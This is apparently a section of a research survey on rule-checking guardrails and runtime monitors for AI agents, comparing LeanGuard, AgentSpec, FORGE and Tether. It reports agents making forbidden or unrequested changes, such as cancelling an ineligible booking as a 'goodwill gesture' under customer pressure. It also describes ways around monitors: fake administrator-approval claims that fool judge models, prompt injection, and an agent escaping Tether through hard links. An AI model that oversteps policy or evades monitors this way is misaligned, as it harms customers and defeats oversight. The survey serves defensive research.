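Other researchers have since tested coded checks on τ²-bench's airline tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks for forbidden changes that are easy to miss because the tool makes them without returning an error. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose checking procedure they had proved correct. The table shows the share of airline tasks completed. The studies used different task versions and different simulated customers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

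| Model | Study | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | *Reason Less, Verify More* | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | Hong and colleagues | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues | 39% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Hong and colleagues | 68% | 70% |
| Five smaller Qwen models | Sankar and colleagues | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues | 73.0% | 75.5% |

The checks helped most where the agent performed badly without them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in benefit between their two models to how often each attempts something forbidden. Without the checks, Qwen3-235B made a forbidden change in 24% of its runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 3.5%, so the checks had little to correct in the second model. Qwen3.6-35B is the smaller model, so size is a poor guide to how often a model attempts forbidden changes.

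A block can also help even when the agent learns nothing from it. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. If code blocks a wrongful cancellation in one of these tasks, the database stays correct even if the agent ignores the error message.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of giving an agent information from the effect of enforcing the rules. In one version, Qwen3-235B received the relevant facts and rules beside each booking it looked up, but nothing stopped it from breaking the rules. In another, the software rejected a forbidden call the first time and explained why, then allowed it if the agent repeated it.

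| Version | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| One warning | 49% | 8 |
| Forbidden changes blocked | 54% | 0 |

Showing the agent the facts and rules raised utility almost as much as blocking did, which fits Hong and colleagues' view that information helps the agent. But only blocking prevented every forbidden change. In one run with warnings, the simulated customer insisted that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking did not qualify but cancelled it as "a goodwill gesture".

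Sankar and colleagues tested this most directly, comparing denials with and without an explanation on airline, retail and telecom tasks. With an explanation, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% without one (*p* = 0.02). Overall utility was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without (*p* = 0.13), but agents with no guard at all completed 72.7%. Explanations help an agent recover, but recovery is rare, and in these tests it did not fully make up for the utility lost to blocking.

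### What a violation rate of zero covers

The zeros in Hong and colleagues' results are guaranteed, because the code rejects every call that breaks one of its rules. The medical tests with manipulative users are therefore less informative than they seem. They show how badly GPT-5 does without the checks (62% of 50 tasks), but the users could not have defeated the checks by persuading the model.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the code. Nobody counted how often the airline's agent broke the nine requirements that are hard to write as code. CAR-bench measures whether a run followed the whole policy, partly with a judge model. That score rose from 83% to 97% with the checks, so a few runs still seem to have broken a rule.

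Permitted actions can also be wrong. With the checks on, Qwen3-235B still made at least one incorrect change in 35% of its airline runs, down from 54% without them. The code could confirm that the customer was allowed to change flights, but not that the agent had picked the flight the customer wanted. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the same model made unrequested changes in 54% of runs, often switching on roaming. The rules allowed all these changes, so Zhang and colleagues did not build a check for telecom.

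GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also old models, and newer ones may need the checks less often. When Sankar and colleagues replayed unguarded runs by five newer Qwen models, they found forbidden changes in only 2% of the runs. The true rate could be higher, because the replay could not test whether the customer had agreed to each change. Even at 2%, an assistant for an airline with thousands of customers a day would make many forbidden changes.

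### LeanGuard and what it proves

An ordinary coded check can contain bugs. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the flight is not marked as flown. If the flight's status is missing from the database, a carelessly written check finds no "flown" mark and allows the cancellation.

Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard to rule out mistakes like this in the part of the program that applies the rules. They wrote both the rules and the program in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each tool call, LeanGuard collects facts from the database and from its own log of earlier events. It allows the call only if

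(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no ban applies) and (no evaluation error occurred).

The last condition blocks the cancellation with the missing status. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as requiring the agent to read a booking before changing it, or allowing a refund only once. LeanGuard logs each call before the tool runs, so if a refund request times out, the agent cannot repeat it while the outcome is unknown. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and expires after a single use.

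The central theorem is that, for every possible history of events, the running program evaluates a temporal rule as true exactly when the rule is true under a separate mathematical definition of its meaning. Sankar and colleagues then extend the result to the whole decision to allow a call. Lean checks the proofs once, when the engineers build the policy, so checking them does not slow down individual calls.

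The theorem does not show that the rules are the right ones. It also assumes that the database is accurate, that every consequential call goes through LeanGuard, and that the software correctly records what the customer agreed to. That last assumption sometimes failed in the experiments, where a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and produced some incorrect approvals.

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect. LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls before they ran. ToolSafe, a guard model tested on the same tasks, did not significantly reduce the share of runs with a forbidden change (1.6%, compared with 2.0% without a guard).

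The loss of utility came from the retail tasks, where the success rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations. The success rate rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and telecom tasks. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule about modifying an order more than once, which the researchers made stricter than the benchmark's policy.

They also tested LeanGuard against prompt injection on DTap, a set of simulated business applications.

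| Outcome on DTap | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Utility collapsed because the researchers let the agents read data but not change it, so the agents could not book trips or place trades. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, utility stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. But that result does not show how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones, since it blocked both.

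In all 289 attacks that still worked, the harm came from what the agent said, and LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. Some agents gave a manipulated diagnosis or made false claims about company policy. Hong and colleagues found that code could not prevent this kind of failure.

LeanGuard can also look for a permitted version of a blocked call. For 88 of 252 denials caused by the values in a call, it found an alternative and proved that the rules allow it, typically in about 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only on recorded denials, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

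### The cost of moving to another domain

Hong and colleagues judged 34 medical requirements enforceable. The benchmark already enforced one, and the team coded checks for another 23. The remaining ten needed a medical expert.

A rule on dosage units, for example, is easy to program. One line of code can look up a drug and reject an order in the wrong unit. The harder part is the list of correct units, which an expert has to fill in for every drug and keep up to date. A rule language such as AgentSpec can make the code easier to write but cannot supply the list. The airline rules needed no such expert because the policy already contained the necessary values, such as the 24-hour limit. An engineer who has built the airline's checks can therefore reuse the six kinds of guardrail in a hospital, but may be unable to finish the hospital's checks without an expert.

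Ten of 34 is only a rough guide to how much expertise a real hospital would need, because AI models generated the medical policy. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules, and an automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then produced 5,138 more candidates, many of them redundant. The researchers sampled 4% of these candidates, had a model merge them into 77, picked 20 of those at random and split them into 38 separate requirements after removing duplicates. A clinician might reject some of the resulting 88 statements, and the hazards the sampling left out could matter more than the ones it kept.

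Language models can speed up the drafting, but the quality of their drafts varies. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B turn the airline policy into rules with a single request, and the result passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. A new draft from the same policy, without two corrections the researchers had made, passed only 28. It would also have blocked 10 of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's own solutions, because it was stricter than the policy on basic-economy tickets. The researchers could identify the bad draft because they had tests and correct solutions to compare it with, but a company entering a new domain may not have either.

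Sankar and colleagues' policies for τ²-bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft the code, and people corrected it. The airline policy takes 288 lines, telecom 136 and retail 97. The other 62 lines are shared, so about nine-tenths of the policy code is specific to one domain. The program that applies the rules carries over unchanged between domains, as do its proofs.

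For DTap, LeanGuard used one template of eight rules in seven domains. Each domain still needed a reviewed contract for every tool, stating which arguments the tool accepts and what it can change. There were 199 contracts in all, from 13 in finance to 44 in telecom. LeanGuard could not work out in advance what general shell commands would do, so it blocked all 2,728 of them.

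## AgentSpec: one rule language for code, robot and driving agents

LeanGuard's proved program works wherever an agent acts through well-described software tools. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tried a wider range of agents, using one rule language for an agent that writes and runs code, a household robot and a self-driving car.

### Trigger, condition and response

An AgentSpec rule has three parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent proposing an action, the surroundings changing or the task ending. The condition is a list of yes-or-no tests, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, send the problem back to the language model for another attempt, or carry out an action named in the rule. The table gives one rule from each domain.

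| | Code agent | Household robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to run a Python program | The robot is about to pour something | The car's situation changes |
| Condition | The program contacts a site that is not on an approved list, and outputs what it receives | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet | The vehicle in front is less than 10 m away |
| Response | Ask the user | Stop | Set the planner's distances: 10 m for following, 15 m for yielding, 20 m for overtaking |

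Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The pouring rule stays inactive while the robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. Just before the robot pours, the software checks the list of permitted targets and stops the robot because "laptop" isn't on it. A houseplant is on the list, so the robot may water it.

The airline's refund check would look like this in AgentSpec:

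```
rule @refuse_flown_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check has_flown_segment
enforce stop
end
```

Someone would also have to write "has_flown_segment", a Python function that looks up the reservation. Most of the domain knowledge is in functions like this one.

The parser and the procedure that matches events to rules carry over between domains, as do the options to stop the agent, ask the user or consult the model. Agents built with LangChain, a popular software framework, also share the same connection to AgentSpec. The car runs on Baidu's Apollo driving software, so it needed a separate connection and its own responses. The events, conditions and lists are specific to each domain, and none of the 43 hand-written rules in the evaluation was used in more than one.

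The reused part of AgentSpec therefore contains less safety knowledge than the reused part of a control barrier filter, which includes the condition that makes a proof possible. For example, AgentSpec has no model of braking, so it cannot detect that 10 m is too short a distance at high speed. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gave about 40 m at 20 m/s.

### Results in the three domains

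Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for the code agent and 12 for the robot, based on the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. They took the car's six rules from FixDrive, an earlier system for repairing traffic violations.

The code agent received 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run 422 programs in response. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly.

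The 91% is the share of programs that the software held for inspection. The researchers then acted as the user and allowed 17% of the flagged programs after judging them harmless. A less careful user might also approve dangerous ones, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts. All the requests were risky, so the test does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

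In tests, the robot carried out up to 79% of the risky instructions in a category without the rules, and none with them. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules.

The car complied with the law in all eight test scenarios. FixDrive's rules target the violations these scenarios test for, so the result shows that AgentSpec can enforce the rules, but not that they would prevent violations elsewhere.

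Checking a rule's conditions took about 3 milliseconds in the code agent's runs, which lasted about 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond in the robot's, which lasted about 10 seconds. Asking a user or a language model takes far longer.

### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, write the rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three example rules and, for the code agent and the robot, a tenth of the risky cases. They then tested its rules on the remaining cases.

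| Agent | Hand-written rules | Risky cases caught | Rules by o1 | Risky cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 91% | 25 | 87% |
| Household robot | 12 | 100% | 10 | 96% or 71% |
| Car | 6 | 8 of 8 | 6 | 5 of 8 |

The robot has two figures because the paper gives 95.56% as both the share of risky cases caught and the precision, which is the share of blocked cases that were risky. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which normally means the share of risky cases caught. If the usual definitions apply, o1's rules seldom blocked anything harmless but missed 29% of the hazards. The paper gives no precision for the hand-written rules, and the closest measure is the robot's loss of about four percentage points on safe tasks.

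Some of o1's rules were too narrow. Its rules for the code agent protected the configuration files named in its examples but not similar ones. Its rules for the robot did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Other rules were too broad. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would also prevent watering houseplants. It also wrote a rule that made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 m. Even with no reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in that distance only from about 32 km/h or less.

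### What a monitor can enforce

AgentSpec is a runtime monitor, a program that watches another program and intervenes. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only halt the program it watches can enforce only safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

"Never cancel a flown booking" is a safety property, because the monitor can halt the agent just before the cancellation. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect that the agent has broken the rule. Safety properties can depend on the past, as Basin (2012) points out for access rules, so a ban on refunding the same ticket twice also qualifies.

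Schneider specified these policies with state machines that he called security automata. RoboGuard's machine for the bleach bucket works in much the same way.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents that use tools. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. It may not email personal information to anyone off an approved list, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Four complications make such rules harder to enforce:

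- **Fallible predicates.** Code can add up transfers, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes a judge, usually a model that makes mistakes.
- **Irreversible effects.** The monitor has to decide before a transfer happens, because it cannot take the money back.
- **Unbounded data.** The number of recipients has no limit, and the monitor needs a running total for each one.
- **Untrusted content.** An incoming email can influence what the agent proposes.

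No single theorem in the paper covers all four. One result applies when every predicate is correct and the monitor allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Such a monitor can enforce a safety property without interfering in runs that obey the rules if and only if its memory can track the history that property depends on.

The monitor cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. Earlier theory describes monitors that hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives, but this works only if the payment can wait. An engineer could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property but a stricter rule.

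The theory also assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect. That is reasonable for an email, but a car keeps moving when a monitor blocks its next command. The car needs a response that keeps it under control, such as AgentSpec's change to the following distance.

### Fallible judges and attackers

Ray shows that when a fallible judge makes a single decision, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of wrongful blocks. No combination of models using the same information can lower that rate, although extra information may.

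A developer can still get a statistical guarantee by testing the judge on known violations and setting its threshold from the results. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below 5% over ten actions, the judge may miss at most 0.5% of violations at each action. The guarantee assumes that violations in deployment resemble those in the test, and the only threshold that provides it may block every action.

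That happened when Ray tested 23 judges on short instructions from AgentDojo. With a miss target of 5% for a single decision, all 23 had to block everything. The small sample probably explains this more than the quality of the judges, because each calibration used 17 or 18 violations and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify 5% without blocking everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

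An attacker can remove the guarantee. Adding a short claim of administrator approval to the text raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. If an attack adds η to the miss rate at each of *H* actions, the bound on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + *H*η. With δ = 5%, ten actions and an increase of 20 points, the bound is 205%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a monitor, but after a block, one may give up while the other attempts another violation. So recordings of unmonitored runs generally can't show how well a monitor will work.

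In 949 closed-loop test runs of a small agent on AgentDojo, a monitor cut the rate of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. It also blocked 78% of tool calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and five only with it.

A developer may also want to check before deployment whether a set of rules can ever block anything. If the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and trigger a rule at zero, no program can answer this question for every set of rules. Ray describes a restricted language in which counters only rise and rules compare them with fixed limits. A program can always answer the question for rules in this language, which can still express daily transfer caps and revoked access. AgentSpec's conditions can be arbitrary Python functions, so no program can answer the question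 for every AgentSpec rule.

### FORGE: what influenced an action

FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (February 2026), records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. It stores these dependencies as a graph and checks the graph with rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. FIDES also tracks the influence of untrusted data, but FORGE can follow that influence through several agents working at once.

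Suppose one agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, and another reads a confidential file. Both report to a third agent, which proposes an email to an outside address. FORGE traces the email back to both documents. A rule can then block any outgoing email that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data, however many agents passed the information along.

The researchers tested FORGE on MALADE, a team of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. The rules required an agent to get a supervisor's approval in each session before it read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Average running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try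 again.

FORGE's results on AgentDojo depend heavily on the policy. All three agents in the table used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES rules, enforced by FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's own rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FORGE's own rules check whether the user asked for an action and where the action's target came from, so they can allow some actions after the agent has read untrusted text. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES because it applied the FIDES rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the hidden variables that recovered much of the lost utility in Costa and colleagues' tests.

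The same engine enforced every policy, but people had to supply different rules for drug labels, airline bookings and emails. Some airline rules also depend on interpreting a customer's stated reason for cancelling, so these checks can be wrong.

### Tether: watching what a command does

AgentSpec's rule for untrusted websites inspects the text of a program. A program can hide what it will do, and LeanGuard dealt with this problem by blocking general shell commands altogether. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the results:

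1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to read a file, write one or open a connection.
3. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks the actions against the policy, then either saves the changes and releases the requests or discards them.

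AgentSpec's conditions can take earlier steps into account, but the language, unlike Tether, does not keep labels on files. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. It uploads the report, overwrites that file with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the inventory's "sensitive" label moved with the data.

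Running the command on a temporary layer also makes file changes reversible until the check ends, but Tether cannot recall a network request after releasing it.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
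| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether could observe as they ran. But the test included only runs that Tether can trace, and it cannot trace databases or background processes. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require a judgment about content. For example, no formal monitor would catch a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

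The results may also be optimistic because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. They also replayed recordings, so a blocked agent could not try another route, which is the limitation Ray identified.

### Correct engines and correct rules

A proof about an engine shows that it applies rules as written. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that for any policy, even a bad one, adding a permissive rule cannot override a denial, rule order does not matter, and a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged.

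They also proved that seven properties of their own 24-rule policy hold for runs of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. Such a proof can reveal a gap between rules, which enforcement alone would not, because the engine applies the rules as written. But the proof takes the labels as given, so if someone labels a password file "public", the agent can upload it without violating any of the proven properties.

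The proofs also don't cover the translation from system calls to actions. The researchers tested that part with randomly generated file operations and with an agent told to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The final result comes from only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain.

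FORGE's guarantee also holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE can't enforce its rules on a raw network connection that an agent opens outside the monitored software. If a language model translates a written policy into Datalog for FORGE, someone has to check the translation before use.

Tether used the same 24 rules for every task in both benchmarks, but each task needed its own file labels and list of permitted hosts. A language model helped draft the policy over repeated rounds of testing and proof. Sistla and colleagues compare this work with SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Security specialists needed around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux.
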